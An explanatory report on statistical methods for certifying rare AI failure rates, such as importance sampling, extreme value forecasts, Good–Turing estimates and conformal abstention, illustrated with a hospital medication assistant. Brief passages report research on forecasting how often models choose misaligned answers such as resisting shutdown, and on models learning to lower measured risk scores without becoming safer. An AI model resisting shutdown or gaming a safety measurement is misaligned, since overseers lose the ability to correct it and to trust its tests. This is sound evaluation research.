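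The researchers tested five freely downloadable models on leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts for each task. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an unacceptable answer was above 10%, and safe otherwise. On the code task, Llama-3.3-70B had 155 risky prompts and 25 safe ones. The other 120 could not be classified because the lower and upper bounds on that chance fell on either side of 10%. For the other four models, between 124 and 161 prompts could not be classified.

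The hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times stricter than 10%. To certify a question at that limit, the search would have to leave less than 0.01% of the probability unresolved. On the toxicity task, the average gap between the bounds for Qwen3-4B was 22 percentage points with answers of at most 32 tokens, and the tree grows rapidly with answer length.

BEAVER's bounds also depend on a deterministic oracle, one that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and they apply to one version of the model at its standard sampling temperature of 1. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues combine the bounds with random sampling. For each of the five models, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of a set of adversarial prompts about email addresses were risky. This result again shows that a model is unsafe. Certifying safety across the hospital's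 questions would require a similar random sample, with tight upper bounds on nearly every question in it.

### An upper bound for vehicles and robots

An upper bound on the failure rate over a whole population of uses is easier to obtain when testers can describe each case with a few numbers. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) derive one for vehicles, drones and other physical systems in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. DNV, an assurance company where one of them works, explains the method in three stages in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*: finding the conditions in which failures are likely, targeting them in testing, and certifying the resulting failure rate.

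In one example, a car with adaptive cruise control has to brake behind another car. The researchers calculated a set of supposedly safe starting conditions by assuming hard braking. They then simulated gentler braking and trained a statistical model to find the starting conditions that led to a collision. These lay near the edge of the set. The final test combined cases from that region with ordinary cases, which limits the weights as described above.

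Because the results are weighted, the usual bounds for counts of failures no longer apply. Dietrich and colleagues use this one:

upper bound = Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Z is the importance-sampling estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results, N is the number of trials, and W is the largest possible weight. The confidence level is 1 − β, so β is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The last term allows for failures that the test happened to miss, and it remains even when the test finds no failures.

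Because of that term, the method needs many trials to bound very low failure rates. For an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the term alone requires more than 86,000 trials, compared with 29,956 for an ordinary test with no failures. If half of the cases come from the targeted region, W is 2 and the minimum is about 172,000. That many trials may be feasible in a simulator, but not when a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each answer.

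The researchers tested the method on more common failures. Their simulated drone left its permitted range of heights in about 1.37% of cases. After a million trials, the new bound was 1.38% and the ordinary bound was 1.43%, both with 99.9999% confidence. The improvement is small, and the failure rate in this test was 137 times the hospital's limit.

DNV stresses that the upper bound depends on several assumptions. The simulator or physical test must represent the real system well enough, and the assumed operating conditions must match actual use. The formula also requires independent trials, a reliable way to detect failures, and known probabilities for the test cases under both distributions. Engineers can specify these probabilities for speeds and distances between cars, but not for every question a nurse might type.

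### Access and outside certifiers

The methods need very different kinds of access:

| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Estimate for each question | Model weights |
| ALE | Estimates before and after fine-tuning | Full token probabilities from both versions |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Proven lower bound for each question | Token probabilities and internal activations |
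| BEAVER | Proven lower and upper bounds for each question | Token probabilities |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Upper bound for a population, at a stated confidence level | Simulator or test setup, and known case probabilities |

An outside certifier who can only send questions and read the answers cannot use the four methods for language models. A method that avoids altering the model may still require access to its internals. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and spend more of the budget on partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure, but they use the model's internal representations to identify those answers.

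*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models produce extremely long responses, using only queries. The method starts with random prompts and keeps the 10% that lead to the longest responses. It then makes small changes to those prompts, keeps the ones whose responses are still long enough, and raises the required length again. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the overall probability. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three stages of 10% and a final share of 33.5% gave a probability of about 1 in 3,000 for responses of at least 20,000 tokens. This took 3,700 queries, and testing the same number of random prompts directly would have found about one such response.

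However, the researchers generated the prompts as artificial strings of tokens from a small model's vocabulary. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore state that their results do not show how common the behaviour is in actual use. The method also needs failures that vary in severity, so that each stage can move closer to the worst ones. Dosing questions might meet this requirement because overdoses vary in size, but an answer about whether two drugs can share a drip line is either right or wrong.

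For the medication assistant, a certifier with only query access can still use importance sampling over groups of questions, as in the example of common and rare drugs. If the certifier samples at random within each group, the weights can be calculated from each group's share of the confident answers in the hospital's log. The reduction in test size is modest. In that example, even with the best split, which puts about 18% of the test on rare drugs, the certifier needs roughly a quarter as many answers as with ordinary sampling for the same precision. To choose that split, the certifier would have to know in advance roughly how often the assistant fails on each group.

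The certifier can also ask the developer to run a method that needs inside access, while keeping control of the questions and the oracle. The certifier can then use direct sampling to check the developer's estimates for the groups where failures are most common. A few thousand answers are enough to test a reported rate of 1 in 100 for rare drugs. But if the developer reports 1 in a million for common drugs, a sample of that size with no failures fits both that rate and a rate hundreds of times higher.

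## Heavy tails across questions and consequences

The hospital's certificate would bound only the average failure rate across its questions, which does not show how the failures are spread. They may cluster on a few questions, they may include kinds that no tester has seen, and a small share of them may cause most of the harm. Each of these distributions can have a heavy tail, in which rare extreme values contribute much of the total.

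### The same average on different questions

Two hypothetical versions of the medication assistant each give 1 false answer per 10,000 confident ones. The even version has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each question. The patchy version never fails on 999 of every 1,000 questions and fails 10% of the time on the other one.

A test that draws fresh questions at random and asks each one once cannot tell them apart. Either version has a 5% chance of giving 29,956 correct answers in a row. The difference appears when people repeat a question. Suppose each nurse has one question that comes up 20 times a year:

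| | Even version | Patchy version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a nurse gets at least one false answer | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| Average number of false answers for a nurse who gets any | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Chance that a question that has just failed fails again | 0.01% | 10% |
| Highest failure probability among 1,000 different questions | 0.01% | 10%, in 63% of such sets |

The patchy version affects fewer nurses but fails them repeatedly. Testers can look for this pattern by rerunning each failed question 20 times. A patchy assistant has an 88% chance of failing at least once more, while an even one has a 0.2% chance.

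### Forecasting the worst question

A hospital may also want to know how bad the worst question in a year of use will be. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, can be used to estimate this from a much smaller test. By its central theorem, if the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel family covers tails that fall off roughly exponentially, the Fréchet family covers heavier tails, and the Weibull family covers quantities with an upper limit.

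Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the theory to language models. For each query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This number is informative even if no answer in the test was bad. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume a Gumbel-type tail, in which the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

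log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

Every tenfold increase in the number of questions then shrinks log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, 1 in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻³, and 1 in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻². The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −3 to −2. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −1.33 for 1 question in 10,000 and −0.89 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 questions would then fail about 13% of the time, compared with about 1% for the worst question in the test.

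Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would give a specific harmful answer. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. About 34% of all forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

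The method did better in two other experiments. In one, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The other experiment used system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. System prompts are the standing instructions that developers give a model. The researchers forecast the highest probability that any prompt would lead the model to choose a misaligned answer, such as one that resists being shut down. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, though the questions were multiple-choice.

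### When the forecast fails

The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight out to the number of queries made in use, and that the test contains the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*).

The patchy assistant violates the second assumption. A test of 100 questions has a 90% chance of containing none of its bad questions, and a test of 1,000 has a 37% chance. If the test contained none, the forecast would be zero, even though about 800 of the year's confident answers would be to questions on which the assistant fails 10% of the time.

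Forecasts also go wrong on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word, using user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast of the maximum was too low at some numbers of queries. At the worst of these, the true maximum was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. These forecasts used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the sample, which may explain part of the error. For some other measures, such as reply length, the average forecast was too high, apparently because the scores approach an upper limit.

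Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. A version of this training that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model can learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, so testers also need measurements not used in training.

For the hospital, the main obstacle is the number of answers to check. Estimating a failure probability for each of 1,000 questions, with 100 runs per question, means checking 100,000 answers, over three times as many as the zero-failure test requires. The result would be a forecast without a confidence level. The method suits behaviour that a program can detect or whose probability testers can calculate from token probabilities.

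### New questions and new wordings

Angell and colleagues make a simpler prediction that needs no straight line. If F(τ) is the share of test questions with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If a model fails more than a tenth of the time on 1% of test questions, there is a 63% chance that it will fail that often on at least one of 100 new questions.

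They tested this on the 7,725 reworded harmful requests described earlier, using the importance-sampling estimates for a random 30% to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were close. But the collection contains 25 rewordings of each request, so a random split puts versions of nearly every request on both sides. The test therefore shows that the method works for new wordings of familiar requests, but doesn't show whether it works for new subjects. The formula also gives a zero chance of anything worse than the worst question already tested.

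Angell and colleagues confirmed by direct sampling how much rewording a request can change the risk. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings, and Phi-4 did so for 5% and 31%. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases that made no attempt to trick the model.

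This matters less for the hospital's average failure rate, because a random sample from its log contains the staff's wordings in their usual proportions.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Testers can also use the estimate that Kalai and colleagues apply to birthdays to predict how often unseen kinds of failure will occur. The estimate goes back to Turing's work with Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

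Suppose testers draw n cases at random, and each draw has probability p_j of being of kind j. The chance that kind j turns up exactly once is n·p_j·(1 − p_j)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected number of kinds seen once, as a share of the draws:

Σ p_j · (1 − p_j)^(n−1)

Now consider only the first n − 1 draws. They all miss kind j with probability (1 − p_j)^(n−1), and the next draw is of kind j with probability p_j. The same sum is therefore the chance that the next draw brings something new. This gives the Good–Turing estimate:

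probability of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) adapts the estimate to cases where only some items are of interest. For the hospital, those are the false answers. Suppose testers check 60,000 confident answers and find six false ones. Three come from the same faulty drug entry, and the other three have separate causes. The observed failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The estimated rate of failures from unseen causes is the number of causes seen only once divided by the number of answers checked, which is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000. If the developer fixes all four known causes perfectly, the failure rate should fall by about half.

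The estimate is rough because it rests on so few cases. If we treat the number of kinds seen once as a Poisson count, its 95% upper bound is 7.75, so the rate of unseen kinds could be as high as about 1 in 7,700. Guarantees that hold for any distribution are much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. For 60,000 answers, that is a typical error of 0.3 percentage points, about 32 times the hospital's limit. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the unseen share is reliable in every case, however large the sample.

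The answer also depends on what counts as one kind of error. If testers treat every false answer as unique, the estimate implies that fixing faults achieves nothing, but if they lump all dosing errors together, it may imply that nothing is left to find. Testers should define the kinds by cause before they see the results.

### Koopman's argument about surprises on the road

The same issue determines how much a developer gains by testing a self-driving car and fixing whatever goes wrong. Philip Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. The first case has 100 kinds of surprise and the second has 100,000, with all kinds equally common within each case. The developer tests for a billion miles in both.

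| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after perfect fixes | no known kinds left | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds, the developer fixes about a thousand faults and the car is hardly any safer. The developer can tell which situation they are in from the number of kinds seen only once, but not from the total number of surprises. If 990 kinds are seen once in a billion miles, the Good–Turing estimate is one new surprise every 1.01 million miles, the same as Koopman's figure.

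*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) and related posts add that real fixes are less reliable than this, because a fix can introduce a new fault. Simulation makes rare events cheap to test, but engineers still have to know which events to simulate. A whole fleet can also encounter the same surprise on the same day, such as Halloween costumes or a blizzard, before anyone can prepare a fix.

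The argument depends on how the kinds of surprise are actually distributed, and Koopman himself puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. Recent recalls of Waymo's driverless taxis fit more than one explanation. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after at least 13 cases of driving into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The hand signals look like a new kind of surprise, while the closed lanes look more like an old one that Waymo had not fully fixed.

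Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, doubts that companies can train cars to handle enough rare cases in the foreseeable future. Companies instead rely on remote staff to help when a car is uncertain. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, and Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly these cases. The medication assistant has the same weakness, since it can refer a difficult question to the pharmacist only if it detects the difficulty.

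### When a few failures do most of the harm

Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably see no prize of $1 million or more, and would miss the outcomes that matter most. Harm from false medication answers could follow a similar pattern. Most of these answers do no harm because someone notices the error or it is small, but a few could kill.

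A Pareto distribution is a simple model of such losses. With a minimum loss of 1 unit and a tail index α, the chance that a failure costs more than x is

P(L > x) = x^(−α), for x ≥ 1

Suppose α is 1.1. The median loss is then 2^(1/1.1), or about 1.9, and the mean is α/(α − 1), or 11. The variance is infinite, as it is for any α of 2 or less. About 93% of failures cause a below-average loss. The worst 1% account for 66% of the expected loss, and the worst 1 in 10,000 account for 43%. At 80 false answers a year, the hospital would see a failure of that size about once in 125 years.

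Past losses are therefore a poor guide to the mean loss. In half of all years, none of the 80 failures causes a loss above about 75 units, and the average loss in those years is about 3.9, roughly a third of the true mean. Estimating the tail index from the data does not solve the problem. With 80 failures, the estimate's standard error is about 0.12, so the hospital could not rule out an index of 1, for which the mean is infinite.

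This is why a bound on the failure rate does not bound the expected loss, which is

number of uses × failure rate × mean loss per failure

Passing the zero-failure test puts an upper limit only on the failure rate. With no failures to examine, the result gives no information about how large a loss each failure causes. At the hospital's limit of 80 false answers a year, the expected yearly loss is 160 units if the tail index is 2, 880 if it is 1.1 and infinite if it is 1.

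### Capping the loss per action

A cap on the loss from any single action removes most of this uncertainty:

| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Mean loss with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 4.7 |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 21 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | infinite | 5.6 |

At a tail index of 1.1, a cap of 100 affects only about 1 failure in 160 but cuts the mean loss by more than half. The cap also lets the hospital bound its expected yearly loss without knowing the tail index. Whatever the distribution, that loss is at most the number of uses times the failure rate times the cap. For 800,000 confident answers, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cap of 100, the bound is 8,000 units. This is far above the likely loss, but it follows directly from the certified failure rate.

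The cap has to limit the harm itself. An insurance policy that pays at most 100 units per claim caps the insurer's loss but not the patient's. For the medication assistant, the cap could be an infusion pump that cannot exceed a set dose, or a rule that a pharmacist must approve any answer about the most dangerous drugs. These measures delay treatment for some patients who need an unusual dose. They also cannot cap every harm, since an ordinary dose of the wrong drug can kill a patient who is allergic to it.

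A cap on the loss from each action does not limit the total loss when many actions fail together. If one faulty drug entry misleads 200 nurses in a morning, the loss can reach 200 times the cap. The hospital would also need to limit the combined loss, for example by suspending answers about a drug as soon as someone reports an error.

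## Conformal prediction and abstention

The tests described so far measure the failure rate at a given release threshold. In conformal prediction, the hospital instead states an acceptable failure rate, and the method uses a calibration set of labelled examples to find a threshold that meets it. This works with any model and any confidence score, because a poor score only makes the system abstain more. However, the standard guarantee is an average over many calibrations, so a hospital that calibrates once may get a threshold with a higher failure rate than it specified.

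### From scores to a guarantee

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues recount in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). A widely used version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration data separate from the training data and returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a model has to identify a drug from a description of the tablet. The procedure has three steps:

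1. For each of n calibration cases, calculate a score for how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable error rate.
3. For a new tablet, return every drug whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 90, and the set for a new tablet is guaranteed to contain the right drug with a probability of at least 90%. This is because, if there are no ties, the new tablet's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 others, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model produces larger sets.

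The argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and future cases could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Random draws from the same hospital log satisfy it. Weighted and adaptive versions of the method relax the assumption for settings that change. The method also assumes the calibration labels are correct, so labeling errors directly affect the threshold.

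Very low error rates need many calibration cases. If k is larger than n, there is no k-th smallest score, and the method has to return every possible answer. Avoiding this requires n to be at least 1/α − 1, which is 9,999 cases for an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

### A rule for answering or abstaining

A nurse needs one answer, and nobody can list every possible answer to an open question. Conformal risk control adapts the method to a system that either answers or abstains. It uses a loss, a number that is high when the system does badly, instead of checking whether a set contains the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines the risk as the average loss over the cases the system will meet. For the medication assistant, the loss is 1 if it releases a false answer and 0 if it releases a correct one or refers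 the question. The risk is then the joint rate, the share of all questions that get a confident false answer.

The assistant drafts an answer to each of n calibration questions and gives it a confidence score. Let E(λ) be the number of false answers that score at or above a threshold λ. Conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold for which

(E(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 counts the next question as a released error. With the 1 included, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on the next question is at most α. If no threshold qualifies, the assistant refers every question.

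For a joint target of 1 in 10,000, the left-hand side is at least 1/(n + 1), so the hospital again needs at least 9,999 calibration questions. With 9,999 questions, no false answer may score above the threshold. If the assistant would get about 1% of questions wrong by answering everything, as in the earlier example, the set contains about 100 false answers. The threshold must be just above the highest-scoring of these, so the pharmacist can check the answers in descending order of score and stop at the first false one. If 80% of the answers score higher than that one, this takes about 8,000 checks, or 670 hours.

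This target is looser than the hospital's own, which applies only to confident answers. At 80% coverage, a joint rate of 1 in 10,000 means that 1 in 8,000 confident answers is false. The hospital could aim for a joint rate of 1 in 12,500 instead, but that figure depends on the coverage, which the hospital would not know until calibration had set the threshold.

### An average over calibration sets

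The guarantee averages over the random draw of both the next question and the calibration set. An unlucky calibration set may contain no high-scoring errors, which makes the threshold too low, and the hospital then uses that threshold for a million questions a year.

When scores have no ties, we can calculate how often this happens. Take the threshold at which the true joint rate would be exactly r. The calibration ends up with a rate above r only if none of the n calibration questions produced a false answer scoring above that threshold. The probability of this is

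(1 − r)^n

For r = 0.0001 and n = 9,999, it is 0.368. About 37% of calibrations at the minimum size therefore leave the assistant with a true rate above the target, although the average over all calibrations is exactly 1 in 10,000. (This assumes that the assistant would miss the target by a wide margin if it answered everything.)

More calibration questions don't reduce this percentage. They allow the method to accept more errors, so the average rate stays at the target, but individual calibrations come closer to it:

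| Calibration questions | False answers allowed above the threshold | Calibrations that miss the target | Rate exceeded in the worst 5% of calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 0 | 37% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 19,999 | 1 | 41% | 1 in 4,200 |
| 99,999 | 9 | 46% | 1 in 6,400 |
| 999,999 | 99 | 49% | 1 in 8,500 |

An average guarantee may suit a supplier that calibrates the assistant separately for thousands of similar hospitals, since good and bad thresholds would balance out in the total number of false answers. It is much less useful to a single hospital, because its patients do not benefit from better thresholds at other hospitals.

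### A 95% guarantee and its cost

A certificate needs the stronger statement that, with at least 95% probability, this calibration has produced a threshold whose true failure rate is within the limit. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give a procedure for this in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, then choose the least cautious threshold for which that bound and the bounds at all stricter thresholds are below the target. When the loss is either 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial (one-sided Clopper–Pearson) bound. For a joint target of 1 in 10,000, this requires 29,956 calibration questions with no false answer above the threshold, the same number as the zero-failure test.

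Converting an average guarantee into a 95% one takes even more data. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do it. The tester splits the calibration set into three parts, calibrates on each and uses the strictest of the three thresholds. The resulting guarantee is looser than the stated target by a factor of e, so the tester has to aim for a rate about 2.7 times lower. For a joint rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs about 81,500 questions. The researchers left it out of their experiments because it would have abstained too often.

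The hospital's limit applies to the conditional rate, which is the share of released answers that are false. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of false answers released, but it can increase their share. Suppose the assistant releases 100 answers, and the only false one has the highest score. Raising the threshold to keep only the top 10 answers increases the conditional rate from 1% to 10%. Conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the true risk can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount.

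*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the hypothesis is that the failure rate exceeds the limit, and the tester certifies the threshold if the data reject that hypothesis. Testing many thresholds would normally give a bad system many chances to pass. In fixed-sequence testing, the tester sets the order in advance, usually from strict to lenient, and stops at the first threshold that fails. The tester can then certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test. The probability of that is at most 5%, so no correction for multiple tests is needed.

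The paper applies this to an image classifier that can abstain, using the exact binomial test on the answers that each threshold releases. It used 5,000 calibration images and aimed for an error rate of at most 15% among the images the classifier labelled, with 90% confidence. At the hospital's limit, a threshold can pass only if it releases at least 29,956 calibration answers, as in the zero-failure test, so the sequence has to start with a threshold that releases at least that many. The hospital can estimate this starting point from the scores in a pilot sample, without checking any answers. If the threshold releases 80% of answers, calibration takes about 37,445 questions, the same as the original test. Learn-then-test does not save any trials, but it lets the hospital choose the threshold and certify it with the same data.

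### Withholding answers and removing claims

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to language models. They asked a Gemini Pro model each question once at its most predictable setting and ten more times with some randomness. The model then compared the extra answers with the first one, and the number that matched became the confidence score. One of their two test sets had puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given a list of sightings. With 3,200 calibration questions and a joint target of 10%, the system answered 6.5% of the puzzles wrongly and abstained on 11%. When the score was instead the probability the model had assigned to its answer, the system answered 8.4% wrongly and abstained on 22%. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

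In these experiments, the choice between an average guarantee and a 95% guarantee made little difference once the calibration set was large, provided the 95% method used a bound suited to yes-or-no losses. At a target of 10%, a few thousand questions are enough to estimate the rate precisely. The choice makes a large difference only at very low target rates.

The match count is also limited in practice because it takes only eleven values, from 0 to 10, and many answers may share the top one. If the calibration set contains even one false answer with ten matches, the assistant would have to refer everything to meet a target of no errors.

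Refusing to answer discards a whole long answer even when only one sentence is doubtful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that removes only the doubtful parts. It splits an answer into separate claims, asks GPT-4 how certain each one is, and deletes those below a threshold. For each calibration answer, the method finds how strict the threshold must be for all the remaining claims to be true, then applies the rule from split conformal prediction to these values. What remains of a new answer contains no false claims with a probability of at least 1 − α, again averaged over calibration sets, and α cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1).

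Filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, and kept most of the claims. Even the best result leaves a false claim in 1 answer in 20, which is 500 times the hospital's limit.

The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions. An answer counts as correct even if filtering deletes every claim, or if it keeps "the usual dose is 5 mg twice daily" but removes "halve it for patients with weak kidneys". The second omission could harm a patient although every remaining word is true. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) also criticize filtering for often leaving answers incomplete or unhelpful, especially when the claims depend on one another. They instead draft several whole answers, discard those whose combined claim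 scores fall below a calibrated threshold, and choose among the rest or abstain. On biographies and mathematics problems, they report that this method gives more useful answers than filtering does under the same statistical guarantee, which still holds only on average.

### Methods for the rate among released answers

Some 2026 methods bound the conditional rate directly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) fix K candidate thresholds in advance, calculate an upper bound for each with an error allowance of δ/K, and choose the most lenient threshold whose bound is below the target. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method returns either no threshold or one that meets the target.

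They tested seven small models on trivia questions, using semantic entropy as the score. Without abstention, the models got 9% to 17% of the answers wrong. With a target error rate of 5%, the models answered between 24% and 72% of the questions when the exact binomial bound yielded a threshold. With Hoeffding's inequality, six of the seven models never got a threshold in 100 random splits of the data.

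The experiments depart from the proof by using the full allowance δ for every threshold, on the grounds that fixed-sequence testing needs no correction. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first threshold that fails, and the published algorithm continues, so neither the proof nor the fixed-sequence argument covers this procedure. On a set of common-sense questions, one model got a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and its average test error rate in those splits was 5.5%, above the 5% target. When a system has very little chance of passing, most of its passes will be due to luck. The guarantee limits how often the procedure certifies a bad threshold, but most of the thresholds it does certify could still be bad.

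*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the user chooses what share of questions to answer. The method sets a confidence threshold to match that share, and a formula gives a lower bound on the probability that a released answer is correct. The confidence score uses the model's internal activations, which are meant to show whether stored knowledge shaped the answer. Across six datasets, 75% of released answers were correct on average, the best result among the methods compared.

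The bound's derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy, a weakness that matters more when errors are rare. For a model that is right 99% of the time, 5,000 calibration questions leave a standard error of 0.14 percentage points in the measured accuracy. That is negligible next to an error rate of 25%, but it is 14 times the hospital's limit.

### The least a system must abstain

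However good the calibration method, a model that makes too many mistakes has to withhold some of its answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the minimum. Let μ be the base risk, the failure rate when the system answers everything, and let p be the share of questions it answers after abstention begins. If the target is met, false answers among those released make up at most αp of all questions. The withheld answers make up 1 − p, and at most all of them are false. Together these have to account for every error:

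μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

Solving for 1 − p gives the minimum share of abstentions:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A system reaches this minimum only if its score ranks the errors it withholds below every correct answer. A 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names in news text has a base risk of 24%, so it must abstain on at least 15.6% of the inputs to meet a 10% target. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a base risk of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%.

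The medication assistant's base risk is about 1%, which counts 80 errors on the questions it answers and 10,000 it would have made on those it refers. The formula gives a minimum referral rate of 0.998%, or about 9,980 referrals a year. The assistant makes 200,000. It would have answered 190,000 of those questions correctly, but its score can't separate them from the ones it would have gotten wrong.

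The models that Dong and Shinnou tested show a similar gap. The table compares the minimum with the actual abstention on trivia questions at a 5% target, for the five models that found a threshold in at least 96 of 100 splits:

| Model | Base risk | Minimum abstention | Actual abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 38% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 6.8% | 28% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 6.9% | 43% |
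| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 7.2% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 7.9% | 61% |

Part of the difference comes from the safety margin in the confidence bound, but much of it probably comes from the score. Qwen2.5-14B made the fewest errors but had to abstain more often than LLaMA, presumably because semantic entropy was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Kotte also tested how often calibration succeeds, using six freely downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and up to six confidence scores. These made 179 combinations, each tested at four targets between 5% and 20%, for a total of 716 configurations. The tasks were extracting names, filling in structured records, answering factual questions and choosing among options. At a 90% confidence level, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 configurations and a bound that uses the sample variance certified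 72. A betting method, which builds up evidence as correct answers accumulate, certified 80, or 11% of the total.

Most of the certified configurations had losses that varied little from case to case. Filling in structured records, where the base risk was 3%, needed no abstention. Of the 628 configurations with more variable losses, the best method certified 8. Relaxing the target to 40% raised the share of successful combinations to 28% for extracting names and 13% for factual questions.

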